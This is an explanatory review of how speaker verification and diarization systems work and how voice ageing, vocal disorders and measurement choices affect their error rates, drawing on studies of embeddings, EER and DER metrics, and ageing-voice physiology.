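# Speaker recognition on older voices: how ageing affects verification and diarization, and what the evidence shows

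## How speaker recognition works and how its errors are measured

Speaker recognition is the automatic recognition of people by their voices, and it covers two tasks. Speaker verification decides whether a new recording comes from the person who claims to be speaking, which is useful to banks, call centres and police forces. Speaker diarization divides a recording of several people by speaker, so that a transcript can show who spoke when. Diarization began in the 1990s as an aid to speech recognition on air traffic control dialogues and news broadcasts (Park, Kanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Review of Speaker Diarization*). People now also use it for meetings, court proceedings and clinical records.

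Researchers often report that speaker recognition systems work worse on older people. In *SeniorTalk*, a collection of Mandarin conversations between people aged 75 and over, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the ageing voice and to a shortage of older voices in the training data. Judging such an explanation requires knowing where a system can go wrong and what its error figures measure.

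### From recording to decision

A verification system first cuts a recording into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds, usually one every 10 milliseconds, and describes each frame by a few dozen values for the energy at different frequencies. At 80 values per frame, two seconds of speech produce about 16,000 numbers. A neural network then condenses these into a speaker embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that has the same length regardless of the recording's length. Embeddings should be similar for recordings of the same person and dissimilar for recordings of different people.

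The x-vector, described by Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues in *X-Vectors* (2018), is the oldest of three families of embedding network that recur in the literature on older voices. The network's first five layers cover no more than 15 frames at a time. A pooling layer then takes the mean and standard deviation of 1,500 signals over the whole recording, which gives 3,000 numbers regardless of its length, and a further layer reduces these to the 512 numbers of the embedding. During training, the network learns to assign chunks of about three seconds to the right one of several thousand speakers. Engineers then discard the layer that classifies speakers and keep the embedding, which also distinguishes between people who were not in the training data.

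ResNet embeddings use a network design borrowed from image recognition. The network treats the frames as an image, with time on one axis and frequency on the other, and shortcut connections add the input of each block of layers to its output. ECAPA-TDNN (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) keeps the general structure of the x-vector network but changes the pooling. Each signal gets its own weighting over time, so one can weight vowels most heavily and another consonants. The pooling also uses the output of all the main blocks, whereas the x-vector uses only the last. The embedding has 192 numbers.

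Most of these networks learn from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from online video. To build the larger of its two parts, Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman (2018, *VoxCeleb2*) started from a list of more than 9,000 well-known people, searched YouTube for each name plus the word "interview", and downloaded the top 100 videos for each. Software then kept the passages in which the right face was on screen and its mouth moved in time with the sound. This left 2,442 hours of speech from 6,112 people, in clips of 7.8 seconds on average; 61% of the speakers are men and 29% are American. Of the 18 public systems that Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) compared in *OpenSVBench*, 14 were trained wholly or partly on VoxCeleb. The speakers vary in age, but the collection does not include their ages at the time of recording, so Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2023) had to use estimated ages in *Speaker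 Verification Across Ages*.

Once the network exists, a person enrols. The system computes an embedding from one or more of their recordings and stores it. The 2024 evaluation plan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2024), which has run public tests of speaker recognition since 1996, provides for one or three enrolment recordings with about 10, 30 or 60 seconds of speech each, and for test recordings of 5 to 60 seconds. When someone later claims to be the enrolled person, the system computes an embedding from the new recording and compares the two. Conventional cosine scoring, which *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (2026) takes as its starting point, uses the formula

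$$s(e,t) = \frac{\langle e, t\rangle}{\|e\|\,\|t\|}$$

where $e$ is the enrolment embedding and $t$ the new one. The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products; the denominator divides out their lengths. The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

The main alternative to cosine scoring is probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), a statistical model fitted to embeddings from many speakers. It uses Gaussian distributions to model the variation between people and the variation between recordings of one person. Its score is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the two embeddings if one person produced both, divided by their probability if two people did. Plain cosine scoring often does better on modern embeddings, according to *SphereVBx* (2026), a paper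 on clustering for diarization, though studies of older speakers still report both. Many systems also rescale the score by comparing the two embeddings with those of a fixed cohort of other people, which is why published scores can be far above 1.

The last step is a threshold. If the score reaches it, the system accepts the claim; otherwise it rejects it.

### Counting the errors of verification

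A test of a speaker verification system consists of trials, each comparing two recordings. In a genuine trial both recordings come from the same person, and in an impostor trial they come from different people. Rejecting a genuine trial is a false rejection, and accepting an impostor trial is a false acceptance. The engineering literature calls these errors misses and false alarms. Raising the threshold for acceptance reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so neither rate means much without the other.

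The equal error rate (EER) is a single number that gives the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. Lower is better. For example, ten genuine trials might score 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.75, 0.72, 0.68, 0.63, 0.55 and 0.41, and ten impostor trials might score 0.58, 0.47, 0.39, 0.33, 0.28, 0.22, 0.17, 0.12, 0.05 and −0.03.

| Threshold | False rejections | False acceptances |
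|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 10%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 10%. With only ten genuine trials, a single recording changes the false rejection rate by ten percentage points. Studies with only a handful of older speakers have the same problem to a lesser degree.

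The EER treats the two errors as equally bad and finds its threshold after the fact, from the trials themselves. A system in service has one threshold for all its users, and at that threshold two groups with the same EER can fare quite differently. The detection cost function deals with the weighting of the errors:

$$C(\theta) = C_{\text{miss}}\,P_{\text{target}}\,P_{\text{miss}}(\theta) + C_{\text{fa}}\,(1-P_{\text{target}})\,P_{\text{fa}}(\theta)$$

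Here $P_{\text{miss}}$ and $P_{\text{fa}}$ are the false rejection and false acceptance rates at threshold $\theta$, the two $C$s are the costs of those errors, and $P_{\text{target}}$ is the assumed share of genuine trials. Evaluators divide the result by the cost of accepting everyone or of rejecting everyone, whichever is lower, so a value of 1 means the system is no better than ignoring the audio. The minimum detection cost (minDCF) is the lowest value that any threshold achieves.

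NIST sets both costs to 1 and $P_{\text{target}}$ to 0.01 or 0.005. At 0.01, the normalised cost is $P_{\text{miss}} + 99\,P_{\text{fa}}$. In the example above, the threshold of 0.50 gives a cost of 0.1 + 9.9 = 10, ten times that of rejecting everybody, while 0.60 gives 0.2, which is the minDCF. These settings suit a search for one voice among many strangers. A telephone bank, where nearly every caller is who they claim to be, would choose different ones. Shangguan and colleagues set $P_{\text{target}}$ to 0.05, which lowers the factor from 99 to 19, so minDCF values from studies with different settings are not comparable. NIST's main measure is the cost at a threshold fixed in advance, reported alongside the minimum. The difference between the two is the extra cost caused by a badly placed threshold.

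Both measures also depend on who the impostors are. Desplanques and colleagues tested one ECAPA-TDNN model on two lists of trials from VoxCeleb. Its EER was 1.12% when the pairs were drawn at random and 2.12% when both speakers always had the same sex and nationality. Recording conditions matter even more. A recent system reaches an EER of 0.14% on VoxCeleb's original test list, but the best of the 18 systems in *OpenSVBench*, a system from the same family, averaged 9.96% across eleven kinds of condition, such as distant microphones, dialects and overlapping talk. A high error rate on recordings of older people is therefore weak evidence about the effect of age unless we also know the same system's error rate on younger people recorded in the same way.

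### Working out who spoke when

Diarization produces a list of time intervals with arbitrary speaker labels, such as A and B, and involves no enrolment or claimed identity. In the classical pipeline, a speech detector first separates speech from silence and noise. The system then splits the speech into short segments, computes an embedding for each, usually with the same kind of network as in verification, and clusters the embeddings so that each cluster represents one person. A common clustering method starts with each segment as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. Xu, Feng and Narayanan (2026), in *Exploring Speech Foundation Models for Speaker Diarization Across Lifespan*, stop merging at a cosine similarity of 0.70. This threshold is much like the one in verification. If it is too high, the system splits one person into two clusters, and if it is too low,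 it merges two people into one.

The steps run in sequence, and later steps cannot correct earlier mistakes. For example, speech that the detector discards is never clustered. Classical systems also handle overlapping speech badly because they assign each stretch of sound to a single cluster.

End-to-end neural diarization merges all four steps. One network takes in the audio and predicts which speakers are active in each frame, so it can mark two people as speaking at once. *Dissecting the Segmentation Model of End-to-End Diarization with Vector Clustering* (Plaquet, Tawara and colleagues, 2025) explains that the network's fixed number of outputs limits how many speakers it can handle, and that long recordings require a great deal of memory. Current systems are therefore mostly hybrids that run an end-to-end network on short overlapping windows, then use embeddings and clustering to match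 speakers across windows. The window length is a compromise. With one-second windows, the network does little more than detect speech, and the embeddings are computed from too little audio. Two-minute windows improve the embeddings, but the network has to track all the speakers for longer.

In *DiariZen Explained*, Raghav (2026) follows one such hybrid through 30 seconds of a meeting with four speakers. The system cuts the recording into ten 16-second windows, each starting 1.6 seconds after the last. About 50 times a second, the network picks one of eleven labels: silence, one of the four speakers alone, or one of the six pairs. The system averages the overlapping predictions and finds that two people are talking at once in 28% of the frames. It then computes an embedding for each speaker in each window, leaving out the moments of overlap, and clusters the embeddings. The embedding network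 is a ResNet trained on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech, so the system still depends on celebrity speech even though it merges the early steps. An embedding network that confused old voices would still cause errors at the clustering stage.

The standard measure is the diarization error rate (DER), which adds up three kinds of error and divides by the total speech time:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{missed speech} + \text{false alarms} + \text{speech given to the wrong speaker}}{\text{total speech time}}$$

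Suppose Anna talks for 60 seconds and Ben for 40, never at once. The system misses 4 seconds of Ben's speech, marks 3 seconds of television noise as speech (a false alarm), and attributes 8 seconds of Ben's speech to Anna. The diarization error rate (DER) is (4 + 3 + 8) / 100 = 15%. Since the system's speaker labels are arbitrary, the scoring software first matches them to the real speakers in the way that produces the least error. Each second in which two people talk at once counts twice in the denominator. False alarms have no upper limit, so the DER can exceed 100%. Ryant, Church and colleagues (2020) mention outliers above 500% in their *Third DIHARD Challenge Evaluation Plan*, the rules of a contest on difficult recordings.

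Published DERs are calculated under different rules. Many studies ignore errors within 0.25 seconds of a speaker change, a margin called a collar, because human annotators also disagree on the exact moment. Ryant and colleagues use no collar. Chen and colleagues report DERs with and without one, and for one of their systems the collar alone lowered the DER by about five points. Some tests also tell the system exactly where there is speech, so the DER measures almost only confusion between speakers.

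Another weakness of the DER, which matters particularly for older people, is that it counts seconds, so errors on a person who says little hardly affect it. If a doctor talks for 90 seconds and a patient for 10, and the system attributes all the speech to the doctor, the DER is only 10%. The Jaccard error rate, which Ryant and colleagues report alongside the DER, averages the errors calculated for each speaker. In this example, the error is 10% for the doctor and 100% for the patient, so the Jaccard error rate is 55%.

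### Three questions about age

The claim that speaker recognition gets worse with age can mean at least two things. An age-group gap is a difference in error rate between older and younger speakers when the recordings being compared were made at about the same time. For example, a bank's system might reject an 80-year-old woman more often than her grandson a week after both enrol. Template ageing is the rise in errors as time passes between enrolment and a later recording. It can affect people who aren't old, such as a man who enrols at 30 and whom the system begins to reject at 45. An 80-year-old who enrolled at 65 may be affected by both, but enrolling again removes only the template ageing.

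Titles do not always make clear whether a paper studies template ageing or the effect of the speaker's age. *Speaker Verification Across Ages* studies template ageing. Singh and colleagues group their trials by the number of years between the two recordings, up to 10 in VoxCeleb and up to 40 in a corpus of Finnish interviews. This design cannot show whether 70-year-olds are recognised less accurately than 30-year-olds. The ageing trials in *OpenSVBench* also test the effect of time between recordings.

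In *The effect of target/non-target age difference on speaker recognition performance*, Doddington (2012) analysed trials from NIST's 2010 evaluation and found that false acceptances become rarer as the age gap between the two speakers grows, with a clear effect already at five years. This can distort a comparison of age groups. If the impostors for a woman of 78 are all aged 75 to 85, while those for a man of 35 range from 20 to 60, she faces impostors closer to her own age than he does. Her group's EER would then be higher even if old voices were no harder to tell apart than young ones.

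Researchers also disagree on who counts as old. Singh and colleagues describe an earlier study whose "old" speakers were between 40 and 50. Two Mandarin corpora of elderly speech, AISHELL-ASR0060 and MECSD, start at 55, and Japanese collections start at 60, 65 or 70. Chen and colleagues recruited only people aged 75 or older. Xu and colleagues report that adults in diarization benchmarks are usually about 25 to 60, so a 57-year-old would count as an ordinary adult there but as elderly in AISHELL-ASR0060.

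## What ageing does to the voice

Researchers classify speakers as old by date of birth, with cutoffs such as 55 or 75, rather than by the state of the voice, which depends on several organs that age at different rates. Phoneticians divide voice production into a source and a filter (Gisladottir, Helgason and colleagues, 2023, *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans*), and ageing affects both. The source is the pair of vocal folds, two strips of muscle and soft tissue in the larynx. Air from the lungs makes them vibrate, and the number of vibrations per second, in hertz (Hz), is the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. The filter is the throat and mouth above the larynx. Its shape strengthens certain frequencies, called formants, and the pattern of formants distinguishes the vowel of "meet" from that of "met".

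### The vocal folds

With age, the muscle inside each vocal fold and the soft layer over it often lose bulk. The fold becomes thinner and its edge bows, so a gap can stay open while the person speaks. Air leaks through the gap, which can make the voice breathy and quiet and shorten the time a person can hold a vowel. Dursun, Altuntaş and colleagues (2026), in *Presbylarynx Revisited*, a review for clinicians, describe these as the most recognisable changes of the ageing larynx. Thinned folds occur in up to 60% of people over 60, according to *Reference values for electroglottographic data of elderly women*. The cartilages that hold the folds also calcify and partly turn to bone. This can stiffen the folds and keep them from lining up properly, according to *Immediate Effects and 1‐Year Maintenance of a Voice Education Program* (2026).

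The changes inside the soft layer are less certain. Clinical papers such as *In-Office Hyaluronic Acid Injection of Vocal Folds in Patients with Presbyphonia* (2025) usually describe a build-up of stiff collagen and a loss of elastin and hyaluronic acid, a substance that keeps tissue moist and pliable. Tissue studies only partly support this. Dursun and colleagues cite a study of male cadavers that found more collagen and less elastin with age, but also studies that found no change in total collagen and one that found no age difference in hyaluronic acid. One layer of the tissue thins mainly in men, while the outer cover tends to thicken in women.

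The muscles and nerves of the vocal folds also change with age. In MRI scans of 44 adults, the main muscle of the fold was smaller in older people. The same review covers a study by Takeda and colleagues, who measured this muscle's electrical signals in 26 healthy adults aged 21 to 72. The signals lasted longer in people over 60, which is consistent with some nerve cells dying and the surviving ones taking over their muscle fibres. A muscle changed in this way may still move the fold normally but control it less finely.

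Doctors call the visible changes presbylarynx. Presbyphonia is the ageing of the voice itself, which becomes breathy, quieter, unsteady and quick to tire. Other conditions, such as vocal fold paralysis, growths and Parkinson's disease, cause the same symptoms, so doctors should rule them out before diagnosing presbyphonia.

Presbylarynx does not reliably predict presbyphonia. Santos and colleagues examined 306 older adults and found that 23% of those with presbyphonia had no significant visible changes, while some people with visible changes had no presbyphonia. Crawley and colleagues compared 100 older adults who complained about their voices with 100 who did not, and signs of presbylarynx on video did not distinguish the two groups. Dursun and colleagues, who review both studies, explain the mismatch by noting that some people compensate for a gap between the vocal folds with good breath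 support or other muscles of the larynx, while a frail person may struggle with a much smaller gap.

### Breath, mouth and hearing

Ageing changes how elastic the lungs are, how flexible the chest wall is and how well the breathing muscles work. A person who has less air in reserve and leaks some of it between the vocal folds has to speak in shorter phrases or work harder. But older adults can speak more quietly than younger ones even when the air pressure below the folds is about the same, so weak breathing alone does not explain a quiet voice.

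Above the larynx, the tongue thins, teeth fall out, the glands produce less saliva and mucus, and the walls of the throat slacken, according to *Machine-Learning Analysis of Voice Samples Recorded through Smartphones*. These changes alter the shape of the filter. Dentures also alter it, because they take up space in the mouth, affect how the tongue and jaw move, and change what the speaker can feel there.

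In *Motor–Speech Performance in Very Old Speakers*, Alantie, Makkonen and Renvall (2025) measured these movements in 50 Finns aged 80 to 100 with no diagnosed or suspected dementia. The participants repeated "pa", "ta", "ka" and then the sequence "pataka" as fast as they could, and told a story. The 28 who wore dentures were slower at repeating the single syllables and articulated more slowly in the story. Age within the group affected only "pataka", which demands the most rapid switching between lips and tongue. An earlier Japanese study of people aged 65 and over, by Kikutani and colleagues, also found that greater age was associated with slower syllables only in people with dentures. Tooth loss may therefore account for some of the apparent effect of age, although it also tends to accompany frailty and poorer cognition.

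Speakers also use their hearing to control their voices. When experimenters shift the pitch at which young adults hear themselves, they adjust their pitch to compensate (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2011, *Auditory Feedback Control of Vocal Pitch during Sustained Vocalization*). *Voice and Temporal Auditory Processing in Elderly People* reports that hearing disorders can impair this feedback, and with it the control of pitch and loudness. The effect of poor hearing on tempo is less clear. Of the 50 Finnish speakers, 24 reported poor hearing, but Alantie and colleagues do not list it among the factors that predicted the speakers' speed.

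### Pitch in men and women

The largest set of measurements comes from Iceland, where Gisladottir and colleagues analysed recordings of 12,901 people aged 18 to 93. When reading aloud, women aged 20 to 30 had an average pitch of 223 Hz. The average was 0.8 Hz lower for each further year of age until 60, then stayed level at 197 Hz, about two semitones below the value for young women. Men's average pitch was stable at 124 Hz until about 60, then rose by 0.6 Hz a year to 136.5 Hz at 90, although the estimate for the oldest men is imprecise (95% confidence interval 128 to 145 Hz). The gap between the male and female averages shrinks from about 99 Hz in young adulthood to about 61 Hz at 90.

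Studies fairly consistently find that pitch falls in women across adulthood and rises in old men, but they agree less on the timing. *Vocal Age Disguise*, a Swedish study of people who try to sound older or younger, gives the usual account that women's pitch falls notably after menopause and men's follows a U-shape, lowest in middle age. Among the Icelandic speakers, however, women's pitch fell steadily well before menopause, and men's showed no dip.

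The Icelandic figures compare different people at one period, so they mix ageing with differences between generations. Recordings of the same people over decades avoid this problem but are rare. *Seven and up* (Fouquet, Pisanski and colleagues, 2016) used a British television documentary that returned to the same men every seven years from age 7 to 56. Differences in pitch between the men were already present before puberty and remained stable throughout adulthood. The recordings stop before the age at which men's pitch began to rise in Iceland.

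### Jitter, shimmer and breathiness

Even when someone holds a steady "ah", no two vibrations of the folds are exactly alike. Jitter is the average difference in duration between one vibration and the next, as a percentage of the average duration:

$$\text{jitter} = \frac{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}|T_i - T_{i+1}|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_i}$$

where $T_i$ is the duration of vibration $i$ and $N$ the number of vibrations. At a pitch of 125 Hz each vibration lasts 8 milliseconds, so a jitter of 1% means that neighbouring vibrations differ by 0.08 milliseconds on average. Shimmer is the same measure for amplitude, the strength of each vibration. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular part of the sound with the noise in it, in decibels. At 10 decibels the regular part has ten times the energy of the noise. Leaking air lowers the ratio, so a low value often accompanies a breathy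 voice.

Rojas, Kefalianos and Vogel (2020), in *How does our voice change as we age?*, reviewed 47 studies of healthy adults over 50 and pooled measurements from 1,475 of them. People aged 80 to 89 had higher jitter and shimmer than people aged 60 to 69, and they also differed significantly from people in their seventies on several measures. Listeners in these studies judged older voices rougher, breathier, more strained and less stable. Men's voices had more noise than women's, and more jitter on one measure.

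Smaller studies support this only in part. Aline Santos and Alcione Brasolotto, in *Abstracts of the Works Presented at the 16th Academic Conference*, recorded 161 Brazilians aged 50 to 79 holding the vowel "a". For men in their fifties, sixties and seventies, jitter was 0.81%, 0.95% and 1.55%, and shimmer was 3.82%, 4.32% and 5.13%. Neither measure rose in women, and none of the differences between decades was statistically significant in either sex. In *Many Changes in Speech through Aging*, the harmonics-to-noise ratio was 13.0 decibels in people under 70 and 11.3 in people over 85, so the regular part of the voice had about 20 times the energy of the noise in the under-70s and about 13 times in the over-85s. Yet jitter was lower in the oldest group, at 2.34% against 2.83%. The paper concludes that variability rises with age, which contradicts its jitter figures, so that result deserves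 little weight.

Much of the difficulty in comparing studies of ageing voices comes from measurement. Jitter values depend on the software, and Rojas and colleagues found little data for comparing results from the same program. They also report that studies used different recording hardware and described their participants poorly. One widely used program has norms for women aged 20 to 45, according to *Analysis of different performance times of the voiced trill technique*, a study of voice exercises for older women. A value outside those norms therefore cannot show whether a 75-year-old woman's voice is unusual for her age.

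### Vowels, tempo and pauses

In the Icelandic recordings, formants changed with age in different ways for different vowels, so a fixed rule for making a young vowel sound old would fail for many of them. The effects were larger and more frequent in women, but usually went in the same direction in both sexes. There is even less direct evidence on articulatory precision, because repeating syllables at top speed measures the agility of the lips and tongue, not how clearly someone speaks in conversation.

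The slowing of speech is better established. Researchers distinguish speaking rate, which includes pauses, from articulation rate, which leaves them out. Alantie and colleagues review a study by Bóna and colleagues in which people aged 66 to 90 articulated more slowly than people aged 21 to 32 in conversation, storytelling, retelling and reading aloud. The older group's speaking rate was also lower in every task except retelling. Researchers disagree about when the decline begins. Two studies found differences as early as 40 to 45, but most have compared people under 40 with people over 60, so they don't cover the ages in between.

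Older people also pause more. Kwak, Liberman and Cho (2025), in *Age distribution of speech duration measures in healthy individuals*, asked 290 healthy people aged 15 to 90 to describe pictures online, and used software to separate speech from pauses. Their coefficients imply that a 75-year-old makes about three more pauses a minute than a 25-year-old, and that speech fills about four percentage points less of the recording. The total length of the descriptions did not change with age. Difficulty in finding words probably contributes to the pauses, so tempo depends on cognition as well as muscles. Among the Finns over 80, those with better general language scores spoke faster.

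### Why age in years is only a proxy

How quickly a voice changes depends on health, fitness, smoking and occupation, according to *Flexible voices*, a paper on how people recognise one another by voice. Teachers, for example, often report chronic voice problems. *Reversing Age Related Changes of the Laryngeal Muscles by Chronic Electrostimulation* reports that older patients in good general health have less jitter and shimmer than less healthy patients of the same age. People born in the same year also differ in dentures, diabetes, lung disease and hormonal changes. An average for "speakers over 70" therefore combines voices that have aged by very different amounts.

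Predicting people's age from their speech is one way to see how loosely the two are related. Hernandez, Pedraza and colleagues (2026) did this in *Speech clocks decode dementia phenotypes, social exposome, and biological aging*, using recordings of 2,928 Spanish speakers aged 18 to 88 from five Latin American countries. The sample included 1,504 healthy people, 1,068 with Alzheimer's disease, 332 with forms of frontotemporal dementia and 24 with mild cognitive impairment. Participants described a short film, listed words by first letter or by category, such as animals, and retold a story twice. Software removed the examiner's voice, transcribed the rest and computed more than 700 features, which the researchers condensed into seven groups. One group covered timing, another covered pitch, including jitter and shimmer, and the other five covered how concrete, specific, common, emotional and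 informative the words were.

The model's age predictions were off by 9.0 years on average. The root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 11.05 years. Guessing the average age for every healthy participant would have produced almost the same error, since their ages had a standard deviation of 11.2 years. The model reportedly explains 44% of the variation in age, but with an error of 11.05 years that is possible only if the ages of the people tested were more widely spread, with a standard deviation of about 15 years.

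The model is more informative about groups. Hernandez and colleagues subtracted each person's true age from the predicted age and corrected for such models' tendency to guess too close to the middle. People with dementia had larger positive differences than healthy people, so their speech resembled that of someone older. In a random pair of one patient and one healthy participant, the patient had the larger difference about 67% to 88% of the time, depending on the diagnosis. The healthy group averaged ten years younger than the Alzheimer's group, but the result held when the researchers matched participants by age, sex and education.

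These results do not show that dementia ages the larynx, because features of the words separated patients from healthy people better than acoustic features did. The study also cannot show that anyone's speech aged faster, because it tested each person only once. Education influenced the individual language features more than age did. Even among healthy participants, the model tended to overestimate people's age from their speech if they had less favourable life circumstances, measured by a score that covers schooling, food insecurity and access to health care.

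## How a changed voice could cause recognition errors

A verification system compares a score with a threshold, so thinner vocal folds or slower speech can cause errors only by changing the scores. Ageing could do this in three ways. An older person's recordings may differ more from one another, for example because the voice tires during the day and is hoarse by evening. Older speakers may also sound more alike, and Chen and colleagues suggest in *SeniorTalk* that ageing weakens the differences between male and female voices. Finally, the embedding network may represent older voices poorly, even when they are steady and distinct, because it learned mostly from younger adults.

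The remedy would depend on the cause. Extra enrolment recordings would help someone whose voice varies, and training on more older speakers would help if the errors come from the network. Neither would help as much if the voices really have become alike.

### A simple model of the scores

Suppose that genuine scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_g$ and standard deviation $\sigma_g$, and impostor scores one with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. At a threshold $\theta$, the false rejection and false acceptance rates are

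$$P_{\text{miss}}(\theta) = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}\right), \qquad P_{\text{fa}}(\theta) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\theta}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

The two rates are equal at the EER threshold. Since $\Phi$ always increases, the two fractions in brackets must then be equal as well, and solving for the threshold gives

$$\theta^{*} = \frac{\mu_g\sigma_i+\mu_i\sigma_g}{\sigma_g+\sigma_i}$$

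Putting $\theta^{*}$ back into either rate gives

$$\text{EER} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\mu_g-\mu_i}{\sigma_g+\sigma_i}\right)$$

The EER therefore depends only on the distance between the two means divided by the sum of the two spreads. Real scores are only roughly normal, so the formula is better for reasoning than for prediction. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula.

| | Genuine mean (spread) | Impostor mean (spread) | EER |
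|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.65 (0.13) | 0.10 (0.11) | 1.1% |
| Only the genuine scores change | 0.60 (0.16) | 0.10 (0.11) | 3.2% |
| Only the impostor scores change | 0.65 (0.13) | 0.13 (0.11) | 1.5% |
| Both change | 0.60 (0.16) | 0.13 (0.11) | 4.1% |

In the first row, the distance of 0.55 divided by 0.24 is 2.29, and a standard normal variable falls below −2.29 about 1.1% of the time. In the last row, 0.47 divided by 0.27 is 1.74, which gives an error rate of 4.1%. Shifts of a few hundredths, which would be hard to see in a plot of the scores, nearly quadruple the error rate.

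The mean scores can be roughly interpreted by treating each embedding as the sum of three parts at right angles to one another: one shared by the whole group, one specific to the person and one specific to the recording. The mean impostor score is then the shared part's proportion of the squared length, and the mean genuine score is the combined proportion of the shared and personal parts. The shared, personal and recording parts make up 10%, 55% and 35% of the squared length at the starting point, and 13%, 47% and 40% in the last row. The recording part grows when a person's voice becomes more variable, and the shared part grows at the expense of the personal part when different people's voices become more alike.

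A poorly trained network could produce either pattern. It might place all old voices in one region of its embedding space, which would raise the impostor scores, or it might encode temporary hoarseness as a lasting trait, which would lower the genuine scores. A high EER for older people could therefore have any of the three causes. Separate figures for genuine and impostor scores help narrow down the cause, as do experiments that change one property of the voice at a time.

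### Hoarse and unsteady voices

In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, a review of voice identification since the 1940s, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue against treating a voice as a fixed imprint like a fingerprint. The signal is different each time a person speaks, and it varies with health, mood, situation and microphone. Embeddings carry information about these conditions as well as about the person.

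Unsteadiness in a voice can itself be a personal trait, so an unsteady voice is not necessarily harder to recognise. Farrús, Hernando and Ejarque (2007), in *Jitter and Shimmer Measurements for Speaker Recognition*, tested this on telephone conversations among 543 people from across the United States. Using only three measures of jitter and shimmer, a system reached an EER of 22.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding these measures to a system that used the sound spectrum lowered its EER from 10.1% to 8.6%.

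Part of this gain may come from pitch. Absolute jitter, measured in units of time, was the most useful jitter measure, with an EER of 26.9% against 33.7% for jitter as a percentage. The same percentage is a longer time in a lower voice, so absolute jitter partly reflects how low the voice is.

Modern embedding networks pick up jitter (irregular vibration of the vocal folds) indirectly, mainly as noise in the spectrum, because a 25-millisecond frame holds only about three vibrations of a man's voice at 124 Hz. The pooling layer then summarises the whole recording. A voice that is rough in every recording should therefore produce similar embeddings each time, and only roughness that varies between recordings should lower the genuine scores. This is an inference from the networks' design, but the experiments on disordered voices fit it fairly well.

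Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification*, studied German recordings of patients and healthy people. For each group of adults, they drew 85 speakers, trained a network from scratch on 68 and tested it on the other 17, repeating this 20 times. People with dysphonia, a voice disorder such as chronic hoarseness, were easier to tell apart than healthy controls, with a mean EER of 2.40% against 3.12%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers treat this as a privacy risk, since a low EER means that someone could re-identify a patient in an anonymous recording. Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification*, cite the same study as showing that patients with conditions of the larynx are the hardest to verify, the opposite of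 what its figures show.

The comparison is imperfect because the patients with dysphonia had an average age of 59 and the controls 24, and the two groups used different headsets. But each network was trained and tested on the same kind of voice, so the study does separate the effect of the voices themselves from the effect of a network's unfamiliarity with them. It gives no sign that disordered voices are inherently harder to distinguish. The mix of sexes does not explain this result, because 76 of the 86 available patients were men, and same-sex impostors normally make the task harder.

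Whispering is a more extreme case, because the vocal folds do not vibrate and the sound comes entirely from turbulent air. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, September 2026) includes whispering in a benchmark that tests 12 embedding networks in 17 experiments, which also cover conditions such as emotional, disordered, accented and noisy speech.

The benchmark's figures should be read with caution. Each is an average over all 12 networks, five of which are general speech models that were not trained to tell speakers apart. These five had overall EERs of 33% to 42%, against 10% to 18% for the other seven. The records of the runs lack lists of trials and individual scores. Not all the results came from the released version of the code, which can load a different network from the one it names. In the benchmark's corpus of disordered speech, errors are so common even among healthy speakers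 that a moderate effect of the disorder could go unnoticed.

The mean EER was 14.8% when both recordings were ordinary speech, 15.7% when both were whispered, and 20.9% when only one was whispered. Losing the vibration of the vocal folds therefore mattered little if it was lost in both recordings. Matching the recordings helped less when the voice was fearful. The EER was 8.3% when actors spoke neutrally in both recordings, 19.1% when they sounded fearful in both, and 25.6% when they enrolled in a neutral voice and were tested in a fearful one.

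### Altered articulation

Dysarthria is slurred or weak speech caused by damage to the nervous system's control of the speech muscles. It is a more severe form of the loss of agility that researchers measure in very old speakers. In InterBias-SV, speakers with dysarthria were no harder to verify than the controls in any consistent way:

| Speakers | Mean EER |
|---|---|
| Controls | 31.8% |
| Mild dysarthria | 32.6% |
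| Moderate dysarthria | 30.2% |
| Severe dysarthria | 32.7% |

The errors did not increase with severity, and the moderately affected speakers had the lowest rate. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also found no significant difference, with an EER of 2.91% for dysarthria and 3.12% for controls. In both studies, each trial compared two recordings of people in the same condition, so neither shows what happens when articulation changes after enrolment.

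Researchers can run that test on patients with mouth cancer, because they can record them before and after a sudden change. Thienpondt, Speksnijder and Demuynck (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Pathological Speaker Embeddings of Patients During Oncological Treatment*, followed 57 Dutch patients through surgery and radiotherapy and for a year after the operation. The patients read the same two texts at every session, with the same equipment. A ResNet trained only on VoxCeleb2, the larger part of the celebrity collection, computed the embeddings, and the researchers compared five-second excerpts. With the threshold fixed at 0.35, the errors were as follows:

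| Recordings in the trials | EER | False acceptances at 0.35 | False rejections at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery only | 1.39% | 4.26% | 0.73% |
| Before and after surgery | 4.06% | 4.03% | 4.08% |
| Before surgery and after radiotherapy | 5.88% | 3.97% | 7.48% |

False rejections increased tenfold while false acceptances barely changed. In the score model, this means that genuine scores fell and impostor scores stayed the same.

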